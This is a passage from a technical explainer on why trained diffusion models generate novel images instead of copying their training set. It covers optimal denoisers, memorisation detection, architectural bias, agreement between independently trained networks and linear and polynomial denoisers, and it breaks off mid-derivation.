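# Why trained diffusion models produce new samples: the roles of architecture, model class and imperfect optimisation

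## What a diffusion model learns, and why a perfect one would copy its training set

A diffusion model is a type of generative model, a program that learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs, and produces new examples that resemble them. During training, an algorithm adds random noise to the examples and adjusts a neural network until it can estimate each clean example from its noisy version. To generate an image, the network starts with pure noise and removes the noise in small steps until a picture remains. Flow and diffusion models are now the main tools for generating images, video, proteins and molecules, according to the survey by Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*.

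The training problem has an exact best solution that can be written as a short formula, and a network that reached it would produce only copies of its training images. Real diffusion models mostly produce images that are not in their training set. Their ability to produce new images must therefore come from the ways the trained network differs from the exact solution.

### Adding noise and learning to remove it

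Write a clean image x as one long vector of pixel values. Adding noise gives

y = x + σε,

where ε is a vector of independent standard normal random numbers and σ, the noise level, sets their size. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, scale pixel values to lie between −1 and 1 and use noise levels from 0.002 to 80. At the bottom of that range the noise is invisible, and at the top nothing recognisable survives. Many later experiments reuse their recipe, which goes by the name EDM.

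The denoiser D(y, σ) is a network that takes the noisy image and the noise level and returns an estimate of x. Each training step draws an image, a noise level and some noise, and then adjusts the network to reduce the squared error. At one noise level the loss is

L(σ) = average over x and ε of ‖D(x + σε, σ) − x‖²,

and the full objective, denoising score matching, is a weighted average of L(σ) over noise levels. No denoiser can bring this loss to zero, because different clean images can produce the same noisy y. Under squared error the best possible output is therefore an average: the mean of all the clean images that could have produced y, each weighted by its probability given y. This is why a good denoiser returns a blur when the noise is heavy.

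That blur contains more information than it seems to. Let p(y; σ) be the probability density of noisy images at level σ. The score is the gradient of its logarithm, the direction in which noisy images become more probable fastest. For the best possible denoiser,

∇ log p(y; σ) = (D(y, σ) − y)/σ².

Nobody can measure the score of real images directly, but the identity means that a network trained only to remove noise provides it.

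Sampling uses the score to run the noising backwards. The reverse process starts from pure noise at the highest σ and follows

dy/dσ = (y − D(y, σ))/σ

down to σ = 0. The equation is easier to read as a single step. Going from noise level σ to a lower level σ′ replaces y by (σ′/σ)·y + (1 − σ′/σ)·D(y, σ), so halving the noise moves the sample halfway to the denoiser's current estimate. The denoiser then produces a new, sharper estimate at the lower noise level, and the process repeats. Karras and colleagues needed 35 network evaluations for each small image.

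If the denoiser is exact and the starting points follow p(y; σ) at the highest noise level, the equation produces samples that follow p(y; σ) at every lower level. At σ = 0, they follow the data distribution. The rest of the argument depends on this property. Random samplers, which add fresh noise at each step, also have it when corrected appropriately, so the argument applies to them too.

### The exact solution for a finite training set

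"The distribution of the data" can mean either the distribution of all natural images, which nobody has, or the training set, which is N images x₁, …, x_N with equal probability 1/N. The loss averages over the training set. Karras and colleagues derive the minimiser of this loss in a few lines.

The noisy versions of xᵢ form a Gaussian cloud of width σ around xᵢ. The density of noisy images is then the average of N such clouds, and the loss becomes an integral over all points y:

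L(σ) = ∫ (1/N) Σᵢ 𝒩(y; xᵢ, σ²I) ‖D(y, σ) − xᵢ‖² dy,

where 𝒩(y; xᵢ, σ²I) is the height of the cloud around xᵢ at the point y. If nothing restricts D, its value at one y places no constraint on its value at another, so the minimisation splits into a separate problem for every y. Setting the derivative to zero gives Σᵢ 𝒩(y; xᵢ, σ²I)(D − xᵢ) = 0, and hence

D*(y, σ) = Σᵢ wᵢ(y, σ) xᵢ,  with  wᵢ(y, σ) = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖²/2σ²).

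This is the empirical optimal denoiser. Its output is a weighted average of training images, with positive weights that sum to one and are largest for the images nearest to y. The weight wᵢ is the probability that y came from xᵢ.

The weights favour the nearest image more strongly as the noise level σ falls. Suppose y lies at squared distance 10 from one training image and 12 from another. At σ = 10, the further image has 99% of the weight of the nearer one. Every image then counts about equally, and D* is close to the mean of the whole training set. At σ = 0.3, the further image has about 0.0015% of the nearer one's weight. As σ approaches zero, the ratio of the two weights, exp(−(12 − 10)/2σ²), also approaches zero, and the output of D* approaches the nearest training image.

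Once one image xᵢ holds nearly all the weight, the sampling equation becomes dy/dσ = (y − xᵢ)/σ. Its solution is y − xᵢ = cσ for some constant c, so the distance to xᵢ shrinks in proportion to the noise and reaches zero when the noise does. The weights must concentrate in this way for almost every path because, as *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes, moving towards a training image raises that image's weight, which strengthens the pull towards it. Even without this feedback argument, samples must end on training images because they follow p(y; σ) at every noise level, and at σ = 0 the density p consists only of N spikes on the training images.

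Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, generated images with this formula instead of a network, using the 50,000 small training photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset. Every generated image they show reproduces a training photograph.

### The smallest example: two data points

Let the training set consist of the two numbers −1 and +1. The two weights are proportional to exp(−(y − 1)²/2σ²) and exp(−(y + 1)²/2σ²). After cancelling the common factors, the weighted average is

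D*(y, σ) = (e^(y/σ²) − e^(−y/σ²)) / (e^(y/σ²) + e^(−y/σ²)) = tanh(y/σ²).

*On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) analyses the same case with t = σ² as the time variable. The tanh in the denoiser is a smooth step from −1 to +1. It is almost flat around zero at high noise and steepens into a jump as σ falls, until the denoiser returns only the sign of y.

In one dimension, sampling paths cannot cross, so the share of the probability to the left of each path stays the same as the noise level σ falls. This determines the paths exactly. The table shows four of them, starting at σ = 10.

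| Start at σ = 10 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.487 | 1.234 | 1.094 | 1.047 | 1.005 |
| 1 | 0.164 | 0.310 | 0.718 | 0.859 | 0.986 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.037 | 0.518 | 0.759 | 0.976 |
| −3 | −0.485 | −0.639 | −0.855 | −0.928 | −0.993 |

The path that starts at 0.1 drifts towards zero, the mean of the data, until σ = 1. It then turns towards +1, and over the last three columns its remaining distance falls from 0.482 to 0.241 to 0.024, in proportion to σ, consistent with the formula. Only a path that starts at exactly 0 stays at 0. A path is still between −0.5 and 0.5 when σ reaches 0.1 only if it starts within about 0.0000036 of zero, which happens roughly three times in ten million.

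The path turns at σ = 1 because the slope of tanh(y/σ²) at zero is 1/σ². Above σ = 1 the slope is less than one, so the denoiser's estimate lies closer to zero than y does, and the path moves towards zero. Below σ = 1 the estimate lies further out than y for y near zero, so zero becomes unstable. Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, found the same loss of stability with the same two data points in a random sampler that also rescales the data, where it happens at the equivalent of σ ≈ 1.19. In their account, random fluctuations around that moment almost entirely determine which data point a sample ends on.

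In the example, the exact solution never generates 0.3 or any other number between the data points. Even if −1 and +1 were two measurements from a smooth distribution, it would generate only those two values.

### Novelty, fidelity and how to detect a copy

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, distinguish novelty from fidelity. Novelty means that the samples contain no copies of training data, and fidelity means that they are close to the true data distribution. A model that outputs static has perfect novelty but no fidelity, while one that outputs its training set has high fidelity but no novelty. A model generalises when it has both, and memorises when it generates near-copies of training examples.

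The usual quality score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), cannot be used to distinguish new images from copies of the training set. It measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones in the feature space of an image-recognition network. Lower is better, so a set of perfect copies gets an excellent FID. Marion and Wu computed FID against both training images and unseen test images, and the two values stayed almost identical even as their model shifted from generating new images to copying. Researchers therefore need a separate test for copying, but they have not agreed on one.

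A fixed threshold on pixel distance to the closest training image is a poor test for copying. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) generated about a million images from 16 models, each trained on half of CIFAR-10. Nearly everything a strict threshold flagged was a plain blue sky or a green landscape, since such pictures lie close to many others. The paper then tested whether the nearest training image was abnormally close compared with the 50 nearest, and identified 1,280 training images that the models had reproduced.

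Gu and colleagues use a simpler version of this idea, now common, which counts a sample as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. The factor of one third was chosen empirically and matches human judgement fairly well. However, if the training set contains the same photograph twice, the rule misses a perfect copy of it because the copy is equally close to both.

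Pixel distances also miss copies that the model has shifted, recoloured or pasted into a new scene, so researchers look for these by comparing feature vectors from a network. The usual choice is SSCD, which *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2022) introduced for content moderation. SSCD turns each image into a short vector, and edited versions of the same picture get similar vectors. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) compared ten feature extractors on ten data sets. SSCD did best on the artificial copies made for the study, while a general-purpose network called DINO did marginally best overall with its vectors compared piece by piece. The piecewise comparison matters for collages, where one generated picture may contain a car from one training image and a tree from another.

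The cut-off is a matter of judgement here too. Marion and Wu count a similarity above 0.6 as a copy. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) uses a cut-off of 0.5, which flagged 1.2% of the images generated from real users' prompts. Some of those were false alarms on simple textures, but the search covered only part of the training data, so it probably missed other copies. Because the measured rate of copying depends on the test, comparisons are safest within one study.

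### Two ways to miss the optimum

A trained denoiser can differ from D* because no setting of its parameters gives D*. The set of functions a network can represent is its model class, and the architecture largely determines it. On the two-point data, a denoiser restricted to straight lines cannot represent tanh, however long it trains. Even when D* is in the model class, the optimiser may stop before reaching it or converge to another function. Marion and Wu describe the architecture as determining the class of functions and the optimiser as selecting one function within it. Any tendency in either to favour some functions over others that fit the data is an inductive bias.

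The two dominant architectures are the U-Net and the diffusion transformer. A U-Net is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small filters at every position in the image. It shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again, with skip connections that carry detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. The U-Nets that Gu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 go from 32×32 pixels to 16×16 to 8×8 and back. In a purely convolutional network, each output pixel depends only on a limited patch of the input. This locality alone can prevent the network from representing D*, because the weights wᵢ depend on the distance between whole images. A diffusion transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention to update each patch with a weighted sum over all the others, so distant parts of the image can influence each other in a single layer. Many U-Nets also include attention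 layers, so the contrast is not sharp in practice.

It is hard to tell why a given network fails to copy its training set. Gu and colleagues trained EDM models on different amounts of CIFAR-10. With 1,000 images and a very long training run, over 90% of the samples were copies, but with all 50,000 images and the standard schedule, none were. They first suspected that the model class lacked the capacity to memorise the full set. But when they gave the training images random, meaningless labels and fed these to the network along with the noisy images, more than 65% of the samples from a model trained on all 50,000 images were copies. This considerably weakens the capacity explanation but does not refute it, because random labels split the training set into smaller groups that are each easier to fit. Marion and Wu go further, arguing that standard networks do have the capacity to memorise, and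 that large models avoid copying mainly because training ends before the memorisation time, which grows with the size of the data set.

Copying does not show that a network has reached D* either. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, trained an EDM model on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and 92.2% of its samples were copies by the one-third rule. They then added noise to unseen test images, one noise level at a time, and checked whether a single denoising step returned a near-copy of a training image. The exact formula returned near-copies close to 100% of the time at every σ below 0.3. The trained network's rate peaked at about 26%, between σ = 1.1 and 5.3, and dropped almost to zero at very small σ.

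To find out which noise levels caused the copying, Dodson and colleagues swapped in the denoiser of a model that was trained on all 50,000 images and copied none of them. Using it only between σ = 0.14 and 8.4 cut the copying rate from 92.2% to 0%, and putting the copying model's denoiser into the other model over the same range raised the rate from 0% to 92.2%. Swaps above or below that range had almost no effect. Their explanation for the low-noise end is that noisy training images there fill only thin shells around the originals, so training barely constrains the network elsewhere. A network can therefore be close to D* on all its training inputs and far from it on a new image. More parameters would not close this gap, because it comes from the lack of constraint in training.

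## Comparisons of independently trained networks

In experiments, two separately trained denoisers usually turn the same noise into nearly the same picture, provided their training sets are large enough. Training barely constrains a denoiser on inputs other than noisy versions of its training images, so the two networks could have produced unrelated pictures. Something other than the individual training images must therefore lead them to learn similar functions.

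Independently trained networks are easy to compare because the sampling equation has no randomness beyond the starting noise. Each network always turns the same noise image into the same picture, so an experimenter can give two networks the same noise and compare the results. A random sampler also works if both networks receive the same added noise.

### Training on separate halves of a dataset

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, shrank face photographs from the CelebA dataset to 80×80 pixels, removed near-duplicates and drew two subsets with no image in common. They trained a U-Net with 7.6 million parameters on each subset, and repeated this with subset sizes from N = 1 to N = 100,000 images.

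With 100 training images or fewer, each network produced near-copies of images from its own subset, so the two outputs were different faces. With 1,000 images, the samples still resembled a training image but were distorted in places. With 100,000 images, the two networks produced nearly identical faces, and neither face resembled any image in its network's training set.

The denoising errors also changed with the number of training images, N. At N = 1, the network denoised its training image very well and test images badly. As N grew, the error on training images rose and the error on test images fell, until the two matched at every noise level at N = 100,000. When the noise is low, the empirical optimal denoiser D* would do far better on its training images than on new ones, so the networks trained on 100,000 images are not close to it.

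Because the networks were trained on separate subsets, copying cannot explain their agreement, as it could if both had seen the same photographs. The experiment shows that the learned denoiser has almost no variance, meaning that it barely depends on which images were in the training set. It does not measure bias, the distance between the denoiser that both networks learn and the best one for the true distribution, so both could have learned the same wrong function.

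Kadkhodaie and colleagues give a formula for what is missing. If p is the true distribution and p_D is the distribution that the denoiser D generates, then

KL(p ‖ p_D) ≤ ∫ [L_D(σ) − L_best(σ)] σ⁻³ dσ,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Both losses are averages over the true distribution, and L_best is the smallest loss any denoiser could achieve there. Nobody knows L_best for photographs. That the generated faces look good is some evidence of low bias, but only some.

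The result also holds for other data and networks. On 80×80 photographs of bedrooms, U-Nets of the same kind again went from copying training images to producing nearly the same samples as each other as the training set grew, although at N = 100 their samples were collages of patches from those images. Two plain convolutional networks with 700,000 parameters and no downsampling, each trained on a separate set of 20,000 bedroom images at 32×32, also produced nearly identical samples. Larger images need more training data, but the amount needed grows more slowly than the number of pixels, at least when the network grows too.

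The two face networks do not always agree, even at N = 100,000. From one starting noise image, they followed similar paths until about halfway through sampling and then produced different faces. The two-point example has the same kind of fork at zero once σ falls below 1. Near such a fork, two almost equal denoisers can turn the same sample into different outputs.

### Shrinkage in patterns that follow the image

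To find out what the two networks had in common, Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined the denoiser's Jacobian J(y), the matrix of each output pixel's sensitivity to small changes in each input pixel. Their networks had no additive constants and used activation functions that leave positive numbers unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Such a network is linear within each small region of its input space, so the denoiser's output D(y) equals J(y)y.

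The Jacobian is approximately symmetric, and so it has perpendicular eigenvectors e_k(y) with eigenvalues λ_k(y), which gives

D(y) = Σ_k λ_k(y) ⟨y, e_k(y)⟩ e_k(y).

The network in effect splits the noisy image into patterns e_k, multiplies the strength of each pattern by λ_k, and adds the results. It keeps patterns whose λ_k is near 1 and removes those whose λ_k is near 0. Both e_k and λ_k depend on the noisy image.

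For the best possible denoiser, J(y) equals the covariance of the clean image given y, divided by σ². In the two-point example, the derivative of tanh(y/σ²) is (1 − tanh²(y/σ²))/σ², and 1 − tanh²(y/σ²) is the variance of x given y. The smallest achievable loss is therefore σ² times the average of Σ λ_k, so a denoiser can only do well if it keeps few patterns.

How few patterns are needed depends on which patterns are used. Suppose the patterns are fixed, the clean image has strength c_k in pattern k, and the noise has variance σ² in each pattern. The best factor for pattern k, chosen with knowledge of the clean image, is c_k²/(c_k² + σ²), and the resulting error is Σ c_k²σ²/(c_k² + σ²). Each term is within a factor of two of the smaller of c_k², the error from dropping the pattern, and σ², the error from keeping it. The error is small if a few patterns capture nearly all of the image.

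In the network trained on 100,000 faces, the patterns with the largest factors are waves. Some run along the contours of the face and others fill the smooth areas, and their frequency rises as λ_k falls. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call this a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis. Finding this basis in a network trained on faces does not show that networks favour it, because faces may be easy to describe with such waves. The researchers therefore trained networks on artificial images for which the right patterns are known.

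The first test used images made of smooth regions separated by smooth contours, with a parameter α that sets the degree of smoothness. Contour-following waves are the right choice for such images, and earlier mathematical work had shown that, in the best basis of this kind, the squared strengths c_k² fall as k^−(α+1). About σ^(−2/(α+1)) patterns are then stronger than the noise. Each contributes an error of about σ², so the total error shrinks as σ^(2α/(α+1)), or σ^1.6 for α = 4. No denoiser can achieve a faster rate on these images. U-Nets trained on 100,000 of them came close to this rate at each value of α tested, and their patterns were waves within the regions and along the boundaries.

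In the second test, waves were the wrong choice. Each image showed a disk, and five numbers fully described the image: two for the disk's position, one for its size, and one each for the brightness of the disk and the background. At low noise, the best denoiser keeps only the five patterns that correspond to small changes in these numbers, which gives an error of 5σ². The trained network kept those five, but it also kept extra waves along the edge of the disk and across the background, which let through only noise. The number of extra waves grew as the noise fell, so the error shrank more slowly than σ². A network trained on a single face at varying brightness had the same fault. Its first pattern was the face, and the next ones were waves that it should have removed.

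The third test scrambled the pixels of every face image in the same random way. This leaves the best possible error unchanged, because a denoiser could unscramble the image, denoise it and scramble it again. But the trained network did much worse than on ordinary faces. When unscrambled for display, the network's patterns still followed the face, but they were noisier and less well aligned.

The results on scrambled faces are the clearest sign in this group of experiments that the architecture matters, because convolutional filters depend on which pixels are neighbours and gradient descent by itself does not. The test does not show whether the network was unable to represent the better denoiser or was able to but did not find it in training.

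Kadkhodaie and colleagues do not formally define geometry-adaptive harmonic bases, so recognising one depends partly on looking at pictures of the eigenvectors. They suggest that the waves come from convolutions, whose eigenvectors are sinusoids, and that the adaptation to contours comes from the activation functions. All their networks were convolutional. If convolution were the whole explanation, diffusion transformers should produce different images from convolutional networks.

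### Different architectures and training recipes

Independently trained diffusion models mostly produce similar images from the same noise. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, compared models that others had trained on CIFAR-10 and two transformers that they trained themselves. They gave each pair of models the same 10,000 noise images and defined the pair's reproducibility score as the fraction for which the two outputs had an SSCD similarity above 0.6.

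Among seven models, the least similar pair had a similarity score of 0.7. For every pair of models, at least 68% of image pairs differed by less than 15 per pixel on average, on a scale of 0 to 255. The seven included U-Nets and a transformer, models with different ways of scaling the noise, a model distilled from another (trained to imitate it in fewer steps), and one trained to produce the clean image in a single step. In a wider comparison of 20 models, every pair scored above 0.6. Models with similar architectures scored higher, as did models distilled from the same teacher, so architecture and training recipe do have some effect on the samples.

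Zhang and colleagues found little such agreement between independently trained generative adversarial networks or between variational autoencoders, two older kinds of model that turn a random vector into an image in one pass. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) argue that this is because rotating the random vectors leaves the distribution of images unchanged, so nothing ties a particular vector to a particular image. In a diffusion model, the score determines the whole path from noise to image, so two networks that learn the same score must produce the same image from the same noise. Matching images are therefore mainly a sign that the networks have learned matching denoisers.

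The models in this comparison were all trained on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between networks with separate training sets. When Zhang and colleagues trained U-Nets on small subsets, the networks agreed because they all approached D* and copied the same images. Agreement fell as the training set grew, then returned at larger sizes, where the samples were new. Zhang and colleagues interpret this return as a sign that the networks learn the true distribution.

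Their evidence only partly supports that reading. On artificial data from a mixture of Gaussians, where the true score is known, the trained network approached that score as the number of training points increased. They also generated 50,000 images with a trained EDM model, trained a new model of the same architecture on them, and obtained a reproducibility score of 0.80 between the two. But those images already reflect the first network's bias, so the result is weak evidence about how well either network matches real photographs.

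In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used trained models to fill in missing parts of images, a task the models had not been trained for. This requires an extra term in each sampling step to make the result fit the known pixels. U-Nets still agreed with U-Nets and transformers with transformers, but agreement between the two families fell noticeably. One explanation the researchers offer is that the extra term pushes the denoiser onto inputs unlike its training inputs. Architecture would matter most on such inputs, because the training data constrain the output least there.

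Wang and colleagues split 60,000 face photographs, shrunk to 32×32 pixels, into two halves and trained a U-Net and a diffusion transformer on each. All four networks generated similar faces from the same noise, and samples from networks trained on different halves were closer to each other than to their nearest training images. Convolution cannot be the only source of this agreement, since the attention-based transformers also showed it. In further runs with 300 to 30,000 images per half, the networks mostly copied training images at 1,000 images or fewer and showed no sign of copying at 3,000 or more. Agreement improved with more data, and the transformers agreed with each other more than the U-Nets did at every size.

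The data also contribute to the agreement between independently trained networks. When Wang and colleagues split a dataset so that the two parts had different means or variances along one of its main directions of variation, networks trained on the two parts agreed much less. A linear denoiser, which uses only the mean and covariance of the data, predicts much of what the trained networks generate, so some of the agreement may not depend on any special property of deep networks.

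These comparisons show that trained networks share a bias, but they give weaker evidence about its source. The results with scrambled faces suggest that it comes from the architecture, and those with mismatched halves suggest that it comes from the data. It could also come from gradient-based training, because every network was trained that way and no study varied only the optimiser.

### Early experiments on network size and dataset size

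In 2023 the usual explanation of why diffusion models generalise was that they were too small to memorise their training data. Yoon, Choi and colleagues argued in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize* that a diffusion model cannot both generalise and memorise. In supervised learning, by contrast, a network can fit every training label and still predict well on new data. Yoon, Choi and colleagues also introduced the one-third rule for detecting copies.

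Gu and colleagues estimated the largest training set at which at least 90% of a given model's samples are copies of training images under a given training procedure. For a standard U-Net trained on 32×32 CIFAR-10 images for ten times the usual number of epochs (passes through the data), this size was about 1,000 images. It rose to slightly over 4,000 for 16×16 images and about 8,000 for 8×8 images.

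The number of parameters alone does not determine how much a network copies. Making the U-Net two and a half times as wide raised the limit about fourfold, to roughly 5,000 images, while adding layers raised it at first and then lowered it. A deep network with 138 million parameters had a limit between 1,000 and 2,000 images, compared with 5,000 for a wide one with 219 million. Changing how the network receives the noise level reduced copying considerably.

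Bonnaire et al. later found, in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, that the training time at which copying begins grows in proportion to the size of the training set, while the training time needed to generate good samples stays constant. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) reports roughly the same proportionality for several image and text models. Both results fit Marion and Wu's argument that training usually ends before copying begins.

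Training time does not entirely replace network size as an explanation for copying. Gu and colleagues gave each dataset the same number of epochs, so a network trained on 5,000 images took about five times as many steps as one trained on 1,000. The first network copied far less, although the two should have copied about equally if the onset of copying depended only on the number of steps per image. Bonnaire et al. also find that overfitting disappears above a dataset size that depends on the model, even with unlimited training.

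*On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* derives a related threshold for structured artificial data. It compares the training loss of a model that generalises fully with that of a model that copies but is too small to store the whole training set. The copying model has the lower loss above a certain model size, and in the experiments models switched to copying at about the predicted size.

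The early studies also relied on the distance to the nearest training image, by which pure static counts as new. In *Understanding Generalization in Diffusion Distillation via Probability Flow Distance*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoided this by using a trained teacher model as the true distribution. They trained students on N images from the teacher, started teacher and student from the same noise, and measured the root-mean-square distance between the SSCD vectors of their outputs. A student that generates static or copies its N images scores badly on this measure.

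The change from copying to generalising depended on N/√P, where N is the number of training images and P is the number of parameters in the student. A student with four times as many parameters therefore needs about twice as many images to reach the same point. Larger students had less bias but more variance, so at a fixed N the error first fell and then rose as the network grew. This rule was found using images generated by a diffusion model, which may be easier for another diffusion model to learn than photographs.

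## Exact solutions for denoisers too simple to copy the data

Very simple denoisers help separate the possible sources of the bias that trained networks share. For some model classes, the loss minimum has an explicit formula, so the optimiser no longer matters. Any new samples must then come from the data and the limits of the model class.

### The best linear denoiser

A linear denoiser has the form D(y) = Wy + b, with its own matrix W and vector b at each noise level. Let μ be the mean of the training images and Σ their covariance matrix. For any W, the loss is lowest when the average output equals the average clean image, which requires b = μ − Wμ. The denoiser is then D(y) = μ + W(y − μ), and its error on a noisy image y = x + σε is

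(W − I)(x − μ) + σWε.

The noise is independent of the image, so the average squared error is

L(σ) = tr[(W − I)Σ(W − I)ᵀ] + σ² tr[WWᵀ],

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives (W − I)Σ + σ²W = 0, and so W = Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹. The best linear denoiser is therefore

D(y, σ) = μ + Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹(y − μ),

which is known as the Wiener filter.

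The eigenvectors u_k of Σ, called principal components, are the patterns along which the training images vary, and the eigenvalue λ_k is the variance along u_k. The Wiener filter multiplies the strength of each pattern in y − μ by λ_k/(λ_k + σ²). Patterns that vary much more than the noise pass almost unchanged, and the others shrink towards zero. The networks that Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined also shrink patterns, but those patterns depend on the input image, while the Wiener filter uses the same ones for every input.

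The sampling equation now splits into one equation per pattern. If c_k is the coordinate of y − μ along u_k, then

dc_k/dσ = c_k σ/(λ_k + σ²),

so c_k stays proportional to √(λ_k + σ²) along the whole path. Noisy images at the highest noise level σ_max have variance λ_k + σ_max² along u_k. If the starting points are Gaussian with this variance, the variance at σ = 0 is λ_k. The samples therefore follow a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of the training data.

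For the two data points −1 and +1, the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, so the best linear denoiser is y/(1 + σ²). The table compares its sampling paths with those of the exact denoiser, tanh(y/σ²).

| Start at σ = 10 | Exact, σ = 1 | Linear, σ = 1 | Exact, σ = 0 | Linear, σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.487 | 1.407 | 1 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.164 | 0.141 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1 | 0.010 |
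| −3 | −0.485 | −0.422 | −1 | −0.299 |

The two denoisers give similar paths down to σ = 1 and diverge at lower noise levels. The linear denoiser's samples follow a standard normal distribution, so about 38% of them fall between −0.5 and 0.5, where the exact solution generates no samples. The linear denoiser also has a higher training loss, 0.20 at σ = 0.5 compared with about 0.07 for the exact solution.

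The linear denoiser still generates new samples when it has reached the lowest loss its class allows, so early stopping and imperfect optimisation play no part here. Whether the samples are good depends on the true distribution. Generating values between −1 and +1 would be right if those two points were draws from a bell curve, but wrong if they were the only values in the true distribution. A linear denoiser trained on these two points generates the same distribution in both cases.

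Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, demonstrated this with two sets of points in the plane, one from a mixture of two Gaussians and one from a mixture of three, designed to have the same mean and covariance. Linear denoisers trained on the two sets generated the same Gaussian cloud. Levine and Weiss also trained a linear denoiser on 1,000 faces from CelebA, then trained a second one on images the first generated. The two models produced very similar images from the same noise.

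### Bottlenecks and polynomials

Levine and Weiss then solved the case of a linear denoiser with a bottleneck, where W is the product of two matrices that pass the image through only r numbers. Keeping pattern k lowers the loss by λ_k²/(λ_k + σ²), which increases with λ_k, so the best denoiser at every noise level keeps the r patterns with the largest variance. The sample's deviation from the mean along each discarded pattern shrinks in proportion to σ and reaches zero. The samples therefore follow a Gaussian with the data's mean and only the r largest components of its covariance. On the 1,000 faces, bottlenecks of 10 and 100 kept the broad shapes and colours but lost fine detail and sharp edges.

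For denoisers that are polynomials of degree d in the noisy image, Levine and Weiss state that the samples depend only on the moments of the data up to order 2d, meaning averages of products of up to 2d pixel values. This is correct because fitting a polynomial by least squares requires only averages of products of its terms, and the noise contributes known constants. They also argue that the logarithm of the generated density is a polynomial of degree d + 1, because a polynomial denoiser gives a polynomial score of degree d, which integrates to a log density of degree d + 1 at every noise level, and hence also in the limit σ → 0.

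That argument needs more than a density at each noise level. The sampling equation reproduces the densities only if they are all noisy versions of one clean distribution. Sarkar (2026), in *Score Shocks*, gives the condition in one dimension. With τ = σ²/2, a true score s(y, τ) must satisfy

∂s/∂τ = ∂²s/∂y² + 2s ∂s/∂y.

Suppose s is a polynomial of degree d in y with leading coefficient a(τ). The last term then contains 2d·a²·y^(2d−1), and every other term has degree at most d. If d is greater than 1, nothing can cancel the y^(2d−1) term, so the condition fails. If d = 1, the condition becomes da/dτ = 2a². One solution is a = −1/(λ + σ²), which gives the Wiener filter.

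The same result holds in any number of dimensions, because adding Gaussian noise to any distribution produces tails at least as heavy as a Gaussian's. A density whose logarithm is a polynomial of degree four or more has lighter tails, so it cannot come from adding Gaussian noise to any distribution.

The failure can change the result completely, as the two-point data show. A least-squares calculation gives the best cubic denoiser for −1 and +1:

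D(y, σ) = [3(1 + 4σ² + σ⁴)y − y³] / (2 + 9σ² + 12σ⁴ + 3σ⁶).

As σ → 0 the cubic denoiser becomes (3y − y³)/2, which equals 1 at y = 1 and −1 at y = −1, and has zero slope at both. Near either point the denoiser's estimate is almost exactly that point, so the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to σ. Every sampling path that does not start at zero ends at −1 or +1, so the denoiser copies its training data. The theorem instead predicts a smooth density whose logarithm is a polynomial of degree four. The predicted log density has no polynomial limit here because its coefficients grow like 1/σ².

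The same reasoning applies to a training set of N distinct numbers. A polynomial denoiser of degree 2N − 1 can map each number to itself with zero slope there, which is enough to copy them all. Whether a denoiser is too simple to copy its training data therefore depends on the size of the training set.

Levine and Weiss's experiments fit this better than their theorem does. Their polynomial denoisers raised 1,024 fixed random projections of the image to the power 3, 9 or 27, and they solved for the best output weights on the 1,000 faces. At power 27, some samples closely resembled training images and others were new. Restricting the denoiser to patches that shrink as the noise falls changed the images but did not make them realistic.

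Large networks break the same consistency condition. *An Analysis of Regularization and Fokker-Planck Residuals in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found frequent violations in networks trained by denoising score matching, especially at low noise. For any imperfect denoiser, one therefore has to follow the sampling equation through all noise levels to find the distribution of samples, because a formula at one noise level does not give it.

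Levine and Weiss's last theorem covers nonlinear networks that pass the image through a hidden layer of h numbers. Every output lies on a surface of at most h dimensions. A sampler's final step replaces the sample with the denoiser's output, so the samples lie on that surface too. In a test with two-dimensional data and h = 1, the samples collapsed onto a one-dimensional set.

This limits fidelity, because the samples cannot fill more dimensions than the surface has. It does not rule out copying, since a single curve can pass through any finite set of images. Levine and Weiss did see copying stop when they narrowed the layers of a network trained on the faces, but the dimension of the surface cannot explain this. The theorem also does not cover networks with connections that carry the input around the narrow layer, such as the skip connections of a U-Net.

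### How closely trained networks follow the Wiener filter

At high noise, trained networks should match the Wiener filter whatever their architecture. Wang and Vastola (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, show why by expanding the empirical optimal denoiser D*. When σ is much larger than the spread of the data, √(tr Σ), the weights on the N training images are nearly equal:

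wᵢ ≈ [1 + (y − μ)·(xᵢ − μ)/σ²]/N.

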